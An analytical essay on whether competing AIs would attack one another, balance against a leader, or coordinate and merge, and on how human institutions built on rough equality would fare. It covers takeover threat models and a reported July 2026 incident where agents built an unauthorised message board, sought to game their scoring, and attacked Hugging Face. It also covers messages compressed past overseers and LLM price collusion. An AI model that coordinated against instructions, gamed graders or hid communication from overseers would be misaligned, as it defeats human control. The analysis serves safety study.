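Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if its chance of success is above (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 50%. If its rivals could retaliate so severely that a failed attack was worth −100, it would need a chance above 80%. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough.

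Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most AIs in the leader's position to value victory far above peace, because a surviving rival might obstruct the leader's plans, or overtake it later and attack. They conclude that leaders will nearly always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. That conclusion depends a lot on what the AI wants. If victory is worth 100 and failure 20, an AI whose goals need only modest resources might value peace at 95, and it would then need about a 94% chance of success to justify attacking. Profitable trade with a rival also raises the chance of success the leader needs, because trade makes peace more valuable and losing it makes failure worse.

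The follower has an easier decision. If it defends itself needlessly, it wastes some resources, but if it doesn't and the leader attacks, it loses everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect it to defend itself even when the defence has only a modest chance of being ready in time. Attacking the leader instead would seldom work, because the follower would have to catch up and finish its attack before the leader finished a defence.

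Their models leave out bargaining, on the grounds that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein later used a bargaining model for conflict between AIs and people.

### More rivals, and doubt about who is ahead

A leader that wants to be the only AI left has to beat every rival. If it has a 90% chance of beating each one, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 59% chance of beating all of them if there are five and a 35% chance if there are ten. An AI that would attack only with at least a 50% chance of beating them all would attack if it had six rivals but not if it had seven. It would also have to divide its resources between the attacks, which should make each one slower. More rivals mean more possible attackers, so every AI has a stronger reason to prepare a defence.

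The leader's chances of beating each rival may be far from independent. If ten rivals all run on the same software, one flaw could expose all of them, and the leader's chance of beating all ten might still be close to 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs more varied, but they worry that this would make it harder to align them all by one method. They also worry that encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lags between AIs, would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs.

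Not knowing who is ahead also discourages attack. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes four months and a defence takes one. An AI that knows it is ahead can be sure of winning, because its attack takes four months and its rival can't have a defence ready for seven. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind has only a 50% chance of winning. Its rival may also be preparing to attack already, which makes a defence more attractive.

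Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein infer that keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' progress could prevent attacks. Political scientists more often see such uncertainty as a cause of war, because two sides that disagree about their relative strength may both reject a reasonable settlement. The recommendation therefore depends on AIs being unable to bargain. Keeping progress secret would also make it harder for anyone to notice in time that one AI was pulling ahead.

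### How much does strength decide?

Conventional wars don't fit the timing model very well, because armies fight each other for months and the weaker one sometimes wins. Economists describe such conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. The usual one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

chance of winning = A^m ÷ (A^m + B^m)

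A and B are the two sides' resources, and m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If m is 1, a side with 60% of the resources wins 60% of the time. If m is 4, it wins about 84% of the time, and if m is 10, about 98%. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding".

We can combine this formula with the attack threshold. An AI that cares only about its share of all resources, and would lose everything in a failed attack, should attack if its chance of winning is greater than its current share. When m is 1 and all its rivals resist together, its chance of winning equals its share, so it gains nothing on average by attacking, and any damage from the war makes attacking a mistake. When m is 4, an AI with 60% of the resources has an 84% chance of getting the rest, and should still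 attack even if the war would destroy a quarter of everything. An AI with 40% would have only a 16% chance against united rivals and should not attack.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. With one of his example settings, 60 units against 40 give a 69% chance of winning, while 600 against 400, the same ratio, give more than 99.9%. If conflicts between AIs follow this formula, a leader could become dominant just because all the AIs grew at the same rate. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula suited conflicts in which the losers can find refuge. An AI with copies hidden around the world has many refuges, but nobody has enough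 evidence about fights between AIs to choose a formula, let alone estimate m.

A resource advantage also matters less if the weaker side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) uses this to explain why poorer parties often gain on richer ones. Suppose two parties have 120 and 80 units, spend some on fighting, use the rest for production, and then fight over everything they have produced. If m is 1, each does best by spending 50 units on fighting. The richer party puts 70 units into production and the poorer one 30, but they get equal shares of the output. The poorer party spends a larger share of its resources on fighting because it has less production of its own to give up and more of the other's to win. If m is above 4, the poorer party can't match the richer one's spending on fighting even by using all its resources, so the richer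 one gets more than half.

This is somewhat encouraging for weaker AIs, which could devote most of their computing power to defence while the leader pursued other goals. But Hirshleifer's parties survive the fight and divide an income, whereas a dominant AI might leave its rivals with nothing to fight over later. Hirshleifer argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that independent parties can coexist without a ruler only if decisiveness is low enough and each has enough income to survive.

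### Allies against the leader

Suppose the leading AI has 40% of all power and three rivals have 20% each. It is twice as strong as any one rival, but together they have 60% of the power. The table below shows the leader's chance of winning under the ratio formula. In the middle row, it fights the rivals one after another and takes over the resources of each one it beats.

| The leader's opponents | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
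|---|---|---|---|
| A single rival | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| All three, one after another | 40% | 68% | 93% |
| All three, united | 40% | 31% | 16% |

Uniting does not help the rivals if m is 1, but it cuts the leader's chance of winning from 93% to 16% if m is 4. High decisiveness therefore makes a strong AI dangerous but also makes an alliance against it effective, provided that the allies fight together from the start. If poor coordination reduced the alliance's strength by a third, the two sides would be equally likely to win.

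Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia in 1805 while Prussia stayed neutral, and he crushed Prussia the next year while Austria stayed out. In 1813 all three fought him together, along with Sweden and Britain, and he lost.

Millidge expects AIs to behave more like the allies of 1813. His evidence comes from games of Civilization between human players, in which weaker players unite to stop an empire that is growing too strong. Small alliances often merge into two large ones of nearly equal strength, which fight each other for the rest of the game. He thinks AIs of similar capability could also stay balanced indefinitely, unless growth is extremely fast.

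The games make it look easier to unite against the strongest player than it was for real states, as Millidge partly recognises. Players can talk to each other instantly and mostly want to win, while the rulers of real states relied on slow messengers and had other goals. Players also tend to start out equal and know the rules for how everyone grows. Millidge thinks that coalitions of rivals became the main obstacle to world domination only in about the 17th and 18th centuries. Before that, in his view, empires mostly stopped growing because they could not hold themselves together.

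### How often balancing has worked

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will resist any state that threatens to dominate them. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, distinguishes "internal balancing", in which a state builds up its own strength, from "external balancing", in which it finds allies. Most of the evidence used to come from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

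*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases from other parts of the world and other times, covering more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency towards balance. Would-be conquerors often succeeded, and when they failed, the reason was often something other than an alliance against them. The cases don't give a success rate we could apply to AIs, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a balance forms by itself. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), a blog post by a political scientist who had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, but perhaps not a weak one.

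States often failed to balance because they waited for others to act. Qi, a rich state and the farthest from Qin, stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other Chinese states. It was the last to fall, and it surrendered almost without a battle.

Other states sided with the strongest power. The companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) includes a study of Assyria. A coalition of about a dozen kings fought the Assyrian army to a standstill in 853 BC. A little over a century later, when Damascus and Israel were trying to resist Assyria again, King Ahaz of Judah paid the Assyrians to attack them. Assyria destroyed both kingdoms. Judah became a vassal but outlasted the Assyrian empire, so Ahaz's choice may not have been foolish.

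States also recognised the threat too late, or resisted the wrong one. In 201 BC, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, which seemed the more immediate danger. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece.

Wohlforth and colleagues put more weight on whether conquerors could govern the territory they took. Those that could tax and recruit from it kept growing, while others overstretched themselves. This gives reason to doubt that the historical limits will apply to AIs, because an AI that captured a data centre intact could run its own copies there almost immediately, without winning over the inhabitants or training officials.

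### Would AIs be better at uniting?

AIs are likely to be most tempted to wait for others to fight the leader when there are many small AIs. In the example with three rivals of 20% each and m at 4, the alliance's chance of winning falls from 84% to 50% if one member stays out, so each has a strong reason to join. If there are 60 rivals with 1% each, one absence lowers the alliance's chance by only about one percentage point, so each might save its resources and hope that the others fight. Having more rivals makes it harder for the leader to defeat them all separately, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, but it may also make it harder for the rivals to unite.

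AIs could be as tempted as Ahaz was to side with the strong. If the leader with 40% recruited one of its three rivals, they would outweigh the other two by 60 to 40. If they then split the losers' power equally, the ally would have 40% of all power and would face a leader with 60%. An AI that looked far enough ahead would refuse, unless something made the leader keep its promises. But an AI that expected one of the others to accept might accept first, because it would rather be the leader's last victim than its next. It is therefore very important whether AIs with different goals could bind themselves to an alliance.

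AIs might recognise a threat sooner than kings did, since they could constantly monitor a rival's purchases, published results and electricity use. They could also miss it more easily, because the leader's best version might be secret and its growth might speed up only near the end. By then, internal balancing (building up one's own strength) would be too slow for a weaker AI that needed new chips or power stations, and only an alliance could help.

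Defence time includes the time it takes to form an alliance, so AIs must form one quickly if attacks are quick. They can exchange proposals in seconds, but they may need permission from companies or governments that take weeks to decide. In cybersecurity, AIs have one advantage over human allies, because an AI that finds and fixes a flaw can give every ally the same fix with little effort or risk, whereas a soldier can't defend two countries at once. The allies would still have to install code written by a competitor, and the strongest AI might be posing as one of them.

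## Would many AIs act as one?

An alliance against the strongest AI would probably end once that AI was no longer a threat. Some AIs might cooperate far more closely and for far longer. If a hundred AIs each held 1% of all power and always acted together, they would amount to one dominant AI, even though a list of their shares would show power divided equally.

Critics of Barnett's argument often expect AIs to act together, but they disagree about how this would happen. AIs might side with their own copies, collude with other models, merge, or unite against people over a shared grievance. Barnett answers each suggestion separately. He also thinks, more generally, that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually, so people will see them uniting and have time to respond.

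### Copies of one model

A developer can run a million copies of a model and give them all the same update, whereas a government that wants a million loyal soldiers has to recruit, train and pay each one. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour groups of copies that behave like a single organism. The paper is about emulations, programs that closely imitate a human brain, but Shulman extended the argument to other AI programs in a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

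Suppose two companies each run a thousand copies of a software worker. In one, every copy wants to keep running, so the company must keep paying for outdated copies or fight them. In the other, copies accept deletion once better-trained ones can replace them. The second company has lower costs and grows faster, and after enough competition most copies belong to groups like it. Shulman compares these groups to social insects, whose workers will die for the colony.

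Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human history show loyalty mostly on a small scale. The cells of a body or the members of a team may work for a common purpose, but species and nations do this far less. This is a fair description of the past, although no species or nation has consisted of exact copies of one another.

Barnett expects different training to make AIs diverse, and sees no strong argument that copies of the same AI would unite, since they may have indexical preferences. A preference is indexical if it refers to whoever has it, like the wish to climb Kilimanjaro oneself. Such preferences can set copies against each other. If the buyer and the seller of a car both use the same model to haggle, the two instances have opposed aims despite their identical weights, because each negotiates the best price for its own client.

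Copies might still find it easier to trust each other than unrelated AIs would. Suppose two copies each have to decide, without talking, whether to help the other or cheat. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each copy scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should cheat. But if a copy knows that the other is applying the same reasoning to the same facts, it can expect the other to make the same choice. It is then choosing between 3 points if both help and 1 if both cheat, so it should help. Researchers have also designed programs that can cooperate in a similar way with programs that aren't copies of them, when each can read the other's code.

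Barnett thinks this misses the main difficulty in coordination, which is communicating and combining efforts without waste. He is right that reasoning alone does not organise a workforce. But people also fail to cooperate because they distrust each other, and copies could distrust each other less. The reasoning works best when both copies are in the same position, and the two car dealers' instances are in different ones.

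AIs can also be alike to different degrees. A reader of *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of AIs that work together, listed nine. They range from two instances that are identical, including their memories, through instances with the same weights but different memories and models that came from the same training, to models with different designs. An argument that works for identical instances may fail for the others.

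Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of a model cooperate when each could gain by being selfish. They created societies made up of copies of a single language model. Members could give each other money, and each gift doubled in value. A recipient could not repay the giver directly, but members could see how generous others had recently been. The richer half of each generation survived, and newcomers learned from the survivors' strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and societies of GPT-4o did worst. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking no longer matters much. But GPT-4o's copies largely failed to support each other even though they were as alike as Claude's.

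Models can also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could pick out its own about three-quarters of the time, and the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. A model may prefer its summaries for their style more than because it wrote them, since it presumably writes in the style it rates highly.

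### The July 2026 attack

The largest known case of instances acting together is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly alone, but about 1,200 were on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents on the board sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

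Most of the other 500 agents seem to have been absent rather than to have refused to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it completely. Several others limited what they did. One vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

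The attack seems to support the critics, since about 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and copies found each other and worked together against instructions. One OpenAI researcher partly explained this by saying that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate orders.

The agents' reasons for joining make blind loyalty among copies a less likely explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The AI judged that 97 wanted to learn how the exercise was scored, while only 21 mentioned helping the others. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they shared a problem and wanted the same information. A copy working for a buyer and another working for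 a seller would have much less in common.

Some agents did volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. But the volunteers often believed they had little left to lose. One agent with plenty of time remaining worried about giving up its chance for the team, then decided its prospects were already close to nil and agreed. Another deleted an experiment that might have helped the group because the experiment could have spoiled the agent's own result. Copies that cared only about the group would not have weighed their own scores like this. These copies seem to have had indexical preferences along with some concern for each other, as human colleagues do.

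The agents' organisation was impressive in some ways and poor in others. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many of the agents that received its orders passed parts of the work on to others. The agents invented rules for reserving shared equipment and for vetoing plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically. But one agent gave the rest only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and another acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

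The group also made one very wasteful mistake. Within hours, it had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But the agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and reject such answers, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. A more varied group might have included a member that tested the belief.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This is an OpenAI model that also made up the other 5% or so of the agents. The investigators caught it making mistakes, and although they found no lies, they could not rule them out.

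### Different models

Barnett's point about competing developers is reassuring only if their models would find it hard to cooperate. Two models took part in the July attack, which is some evidence that they wouldn't, but OpenAI had made both. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

Models from different companies also make more similar mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

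Similar mistakes do not imply similar goals. Two chess players who learned from the same books may make the same errors while trying hard to beat each other. But similarity should make it easier for AIs to predict each other, and sometimes they need little more than that to collude.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, and their instructions told them to seek profit without mentioning collusion. Over 300 rounds, they arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much higher the prices were. The experiment shows that copies of the same model can cooperate even when they work for rival clients, if there is a third party to exploit, in this case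 the customers. It does not show that models from different companies would collude, because both agents ran on the same model.

Isolating AIs from each other seems worthwhile, since the July agents could do little together before they found each other. One of Barnett's readers, an engineer who worked on machine-learning systems, thought it fairly straightforward to stop AIs coordinating by making it nearly impossible for them to exchange messages. But isolation is harder to achieve than the engineer suggested, since the July agents were supposed to be isolated and still found each other. It also does not prevent collusion like that of the pricing agents, which did not need messages.

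Groups may also lack the single-mindedness that makes a dominant AI frightening. *AGIs as collectives* argues that a group is likely to be less goal-directed than one AI of the same ability, because its members may pursue different goals. But the essay adds that rivalry within a group can make it more dangerous to outsiders, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

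### Trading or merging

AIs that collude still have separate goals, so one may cheat another when circumstances change. A merger would remove the reason to cheat. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue both their goals.

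In a value merger, two AI systems agree to become, or be replaced by, one system that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Suppose systems A and B could divide 100 units of land on Earth and 100 units of room in space. A values each unit of land at 3 and each unit of space at 1, while B values land at 1 and space at 3. A war would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner.

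| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War, with even chances | 160 | 160 |
| Each takes half the land and half the space | 200 | 200 |
| A merged AI uses the land for A's goal and the space for B's | 300 | 300 |

A and B could also reach the last row by trading, but then each would have to keep paying for defences against the other.

Barnett replies that current AIs cannot merge. When a reader objected that developers routinely merge models by combining their weights, Barnett explained that he had meant merging goals, which is very different. Averaging weights can fail when networks learned separately. For example, two tiny networks might each have one unit that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, but in the opposite order. Averaging them would give two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the new network could not tell the animals apart. Averaging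 works much better for models adapted from the same original, because their units still match, and developers use it to combine skills.

Even if averaging two AIs' weights produces a working model, its goals need not be a compromise between theirs, because a model's goals depend on many weights working together. A compromise could also satisfy neither AI, as when one wants to drive to Edinburgh, the other wants to drive to Cardiff, and the chosen destination is halfway between.

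For a value merger, each AI would have to find out what the other really wants. B might exaggerate how much it cares about land to win a concession, and an AI able to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Enforcing the agreement may be easier. In one proposal from an online discussion, the two AIs agree on a design for their successor and build it where both can watch. They then gradually transfer their resources to it and shut down. If one side stops halfway, the other can stop too. Each would still have to make sure that the other had not hidden a copy of itself.

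Bargaining power would determine the shares. Suppose A had an 80% chance of winning a war. War would then be worth 256 to A and 64 to B. Under a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash, the two sides would agree on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. A would get all the land and about 17% of the space, which is worth 317 to A and 248 to B. A's four-to-one advantage in war gives it only a modest advantage in the deal, because war is wasteful and the two want different things.

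The formula also rewards extortion. If B built a weapon that would destroy everything in a war, war would be worth nothing to either side, and the formula would give them 300 each. B would gain 52 by making the world more dangerous. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to distinguish fair bargaining from threats like this.

A small change in the weights can greatly change the outcome. In this example, a merged AI that gave A's goal any weight between a quarter and three-quarters would divide things as in the last row of the table. With a weight just above three-quarters, it would use everything for A's goal. Cautious AIs might therefore specify how much land and space each goal gets instead of relying on weights.

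Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* and saw a problem for AI safety. Developers may want an AI to let people shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI could hardly merge with one that refuses human control, because the merged AI could not do both. If mergers bring large advantages, the AIs that are safest for people might not get them.

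Barnett is right that nobody has seen a value merger, but as his critic pointed out, that is weak evidence about future AIs. Most current systems do not own anything or have stable goals of their own, so they have little to merge.

### A shared grievance

AIs with different goals might also unite because people treat them all badly. If the law made every AI someone's property, most AIs with plans of their own could gain by overturning that law. Barnett considers this a significant risk but thinks people can reduce it by giving AIs legal rights, so that they have less reason to revolt.

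One of his readers doubted that this could happen fast enough. Suppose AIs could own property but not vote, and acquired more than 95% of all capital within a few years. Governments might well tax it away or seize it, and the AIs would know that. They might also expect their makers to replace them soon with models that had other goals, so they could not wait decades for reform. Giving them the vote would require new rules, because if each copy had a vote, an AI could win an election by copying itself. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and a stronger reason to expect a sudden, violent takeover than the other arguments he had been answering. He hoped flexible institutions would give AIs better options than a coup.

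Another reader thought that AIs could take resources from people without needing to unite, just as Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. In that case, people could lose nearly all their power to competing AIs without any AI or alliance becoming dominant.

The July agents' recorded reasons were about the exercise, and Wijk and colleagues report no complaints about how people treated the agents. The agents rarely tried to deceive people. A common obstacle was enough to make them act together, so good treatment might prevent a revolt without preventing AIs from acting together for other reasons.

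### Would people notice in time?

Barnett argues that coordination is a matter of degree. If it improves gradually, he expects power to become concentrated gradually too, so people could stop the process once the harm became noticeable.

But a steady improvement can have sudden effects. Suppose 100 AIs each have 1% of all power, and the largest group that can hold together starts with two members and doubles every year. After four years it has 32 members, and the rest could still resist it. A year later it has 64 and is stronger than all the others combined.

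The events of 2026 support Barnett on some points. According to OpenAI, agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, so there was some warning. People also noticed and reacted, much as Barnett expects. When the agents' activity overloaded a system and caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and erased the messages. After the attack, it deactivated the unreleased model and let outsiders study the transcripts.

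But their first reaction did not work. OpenAI began restarting its experiments on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July a new message board had appeared. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting on it. On 11 July, the proportion of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. This happened because one agent had found a way in and told the rest, not because the agents had become better at coordinating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

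The July attack was hard to reconstruct, although the agents rarely tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. Future AIs may be even harder to follow. A reader of *AGIs as collectives* pointed out that if people limit how much AIs can send each other, the AIs have a reason to compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

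People do not always deal with dangers they can see. Another of Barnett's readers gave climate change, ransomware and nuclear weapons ready to launch on warning as examples. Coordination among AIs may be especially hard to restrict because it is also useful. Companies want agents that can divide up a software project, and such agents can probably also divide up an attack.

Barnett also expects people to hand control to AIs while AIs coordinate only somewhat better than humans do, and far from perfectly. If AIs later become able to act as one, he would leave that problem to our smarter descendants. A reader asked how he knew the problem would still be solvable by then, since the only solution might be to keep people in charge. Barnett answered that he did not know, but that a problem that is neither close nor certain to arise is usually better left to people who know more. That is reasonable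 when those who inherit the problem also want to solve it, but here they would include the AIs, some of which might gain by uniting.

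## Which arguments about human society depend on rough equality, and do they hold for AIs?

Barnett expects AIs to inherit our institutions, including property and contracts. Several famous explanations of why people respect such institutions assume rough equality, meaning that no party is strong enough to ignore the others' resistance. If some AIs are far stronger than the rest, or all of them are far stronger than people, the institutions might survive for a while after the reasons for respecting them have gone.

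### What equality does in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are equal in the way that matters most for their safety. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because good sense comes from experience and everyone has the same amount of time to gain it.

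Hobbes argued that this equality leads to conflict rather than fair treatment. Two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Everyone would be safer if they all gave up the right to take whatever they could, but anyone who gave it up alone would be vulnerable to the rest. Promising to give it up together isn't enough, because whoever keeps the promise first can't be sure the others will. Hobbes concluded that such agreements are reliable only under a common power strong enough to enforce them.

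In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume asked what we would owe to rational creatures who lived among us but were so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we should treat them gently, out of humanity, but would not owe them justice. They could not own anything against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures could obey us and resent us, but would neither help make the rules of justice nor benefit from them.

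Hume's examples suggest that the weak can't safely rely on the strong to treat them gently. Europeans felt so superior to Native Americans, he wrote, that they abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as justice. He also thought that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could usually win over enough men to prevent it. So a weak group may do quite well if the strong don't stay united.

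In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls drew on Hume to list the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. People must live in the same territory, want different things, and have enough resources to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to make it unnecessary. They must also have powers similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and the others must be able to block anyone's plans by uniting.

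Rawls did not think that strength should decide what is fair. He criticised a calculation that divides evenings between two musicians, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, who disturb each other when they play. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence, so Matthew can threaten to play and gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls wanted people to choose principles without knowing how strong or clever they were, so that nobody could use a threat like this. In his theory, rough equality is part of the normal setting in which questions of justice arise, but this does not mean that the strong may do whatever they like to people outside that setting.

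### How foragers stay equal

Hobbes was mostly guessing about life without government, but anthropologists have since studied people who live with very little of it. In small nomadic bands of foragers, the men at least usually treat each other as political equals. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that humans tend to form hierarchies, as the other African apes do, and that foragers stay equal because the weak unite to dominate the strong. He thinks that if they stopped, somebody would take over.

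They rarely need to start with violence. *Boehm*, a university summary of Boehm's work (SIUE), lists cool greetings, ridicule, disobedience, desertion and expulsion among the methods, with execution as the last resort. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) gives cases of execution from several continents. The !Kung of southern Africa have put extremely aggressive men to death, and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who was making his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, a single person can kill a bully by stealth at little risk, much as Hobbes supposed.

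A whole band can kill a would-be ruler fairly easily because he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Killing him is harder in societies where clans avenge their dead, although his own clan can still do it without starting a feud.

Other anthropologists have explained equality among foragers by their circumstances. People who move camp often can't accumulate much property, for instance, and widely scattered food is hard for one person to control. Boehm and colleagues object that none of these explanations covers all the herders and farmers who are also egalitarian. Still, it must be easier to restrain someone who can't build up wealth, and an AI could do so very quickly.

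### The argument they have in common

Hobbes, Hume, Rawls and Boehm were trying to explain different things, but we can find roughly the same argument in all of them:

1. No one can safely ignore the others.
2. Each party therefore does better by accepting shared rules than by taking whatever it can.
3. The rules therefore hold.

The third step does not follow automatically. Everyone may gain from a rule and still be tempted to break it, which is why Hobbes wanted a ruler. The foragers Boehm describes manage without a ruler because they punish offenders together.

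Someone might be unable to ignore others either because they could hurt him or because he might need their help. Hume imagined people who could each survive and reproduce alone, and thought they would be incapable of justice. An AI that could repair its own hardware and copy itself would be a bit like them. It might not need anyone else, even if others could still harm it.

Both reasons appear in a simple condition for a selfish party to obey a rule:

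chance of punishment × cost of punishment + value of lost cooperation > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a man could steal something worth 10. If there is a 5% chance that the owner's friends will kill him, and he counts his death as a loss of 1,000, his expected loss is 50, so he should not steal it. Suppose instead that the thief is an AI with good backups. The owner's friends can destroy only some hardware and a day's work, worth 40 in all, so at the same 5% chance the AI's expected loss is 2. It will steal unless it would also lose more than 8 from reduced cooperation.

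### Which human facts support the first step?

Hobbes counted fear of death among the passions that lead people towards peace. A person can't survive losing their only body, but an AI with copies in a dozen places has much less to fear from losing one of them. It does need computers to run on, because a stored file of weights has little power until it is running. Rivals that can't destroy an AI may still be able to take its computers, money and factories, and the threat of losing them could deter it almost as well as death deters us.

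People are also vulnerable when they sleep. Hobbes observed that we lock our doors before going to bed, even though there are laws and officers to protect us. An AI can always keep some instances on watch. This is probably the least important difference, since states have posted guards at night for thousands of years and have still been defeated. AIs can also be vulnerable at certain times, such as when someone installs a faulty update on every copy at once.

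The narrow range of human ability is harder to replace. Hobbes relied on everyone having the same amount of time to gain experience, but an AI with 10,000 copies could gain 10,000 years of experience in one year, if it could combine what they learned. An AI with a tenth of the hardware would gain a tenth as much. AIs might still be close in ability if they had similar hardware and learned from each other's discoveries, but they would have no shared limit like the human body and lifespan to keep them close.

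Finally, rulers need willing helpers. A king can't collect taxes, guard his palace and fight a war by himself, so he must keep enough people willing to do these things for him. Even his bodyguards can turn on him, as officers of the Roman emperor Caligula's guard did when they killed him in AD 41.

This need for helpers seems to matter more than the other three facts. Human bodies have hardly changed in the last 12,000 years, and people have always slept, but the distribution of power has changed enormously. According to Boehm, humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, and by about 5,000 years ago they were increasingly living in chiefdoms with hereditary leaders. Some of these chiefdoms grew into civilisations whose rulers were often despots. A pharaoh was as physically vulnerable as a forager, but he had guards, grain to feed them, and officials who depended on his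 favour. So the bodily equality that Hobbes described did not keep people politically equal once some of them could reward others for their loyalty.

Automation could remove much of what remains of this restraint. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* predicts that AI will make governments and elites more powerful and less dependent on the population, through better surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and armies of autonomous weapons. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, Hadshar thinks that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could remain formally in place but stop having much effect, because even the largest projects would no longer need people.

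An AI would also need helpers, but they could be its own copies. If the copies were loyal, an AI would resemble a clan more than a single forager. Outsiders who attacked one copy would have to fight the rest, and the copies would be unlikely to turn on one another for being too ambitious on their behalf. If copies have preferences of their own, as the July agents seem to have had, an ambitious AI might have to worry that the copies guarding it would turn on it.

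### Ten AIs and a powerless humanity

The equal-power argument could apply to AIs dealing with each other or to AIs dealing with people. The two cases are easy to confuse, because "AIs will respect property" could refer to other AIs' property or to people's.

Suppose ten AIs each control 9.5% of the world's resources. People own the other 5%, but they can't defend it, and no AI needs their work. Each AI cares only about how much it has. Here are three things the AIs might do:

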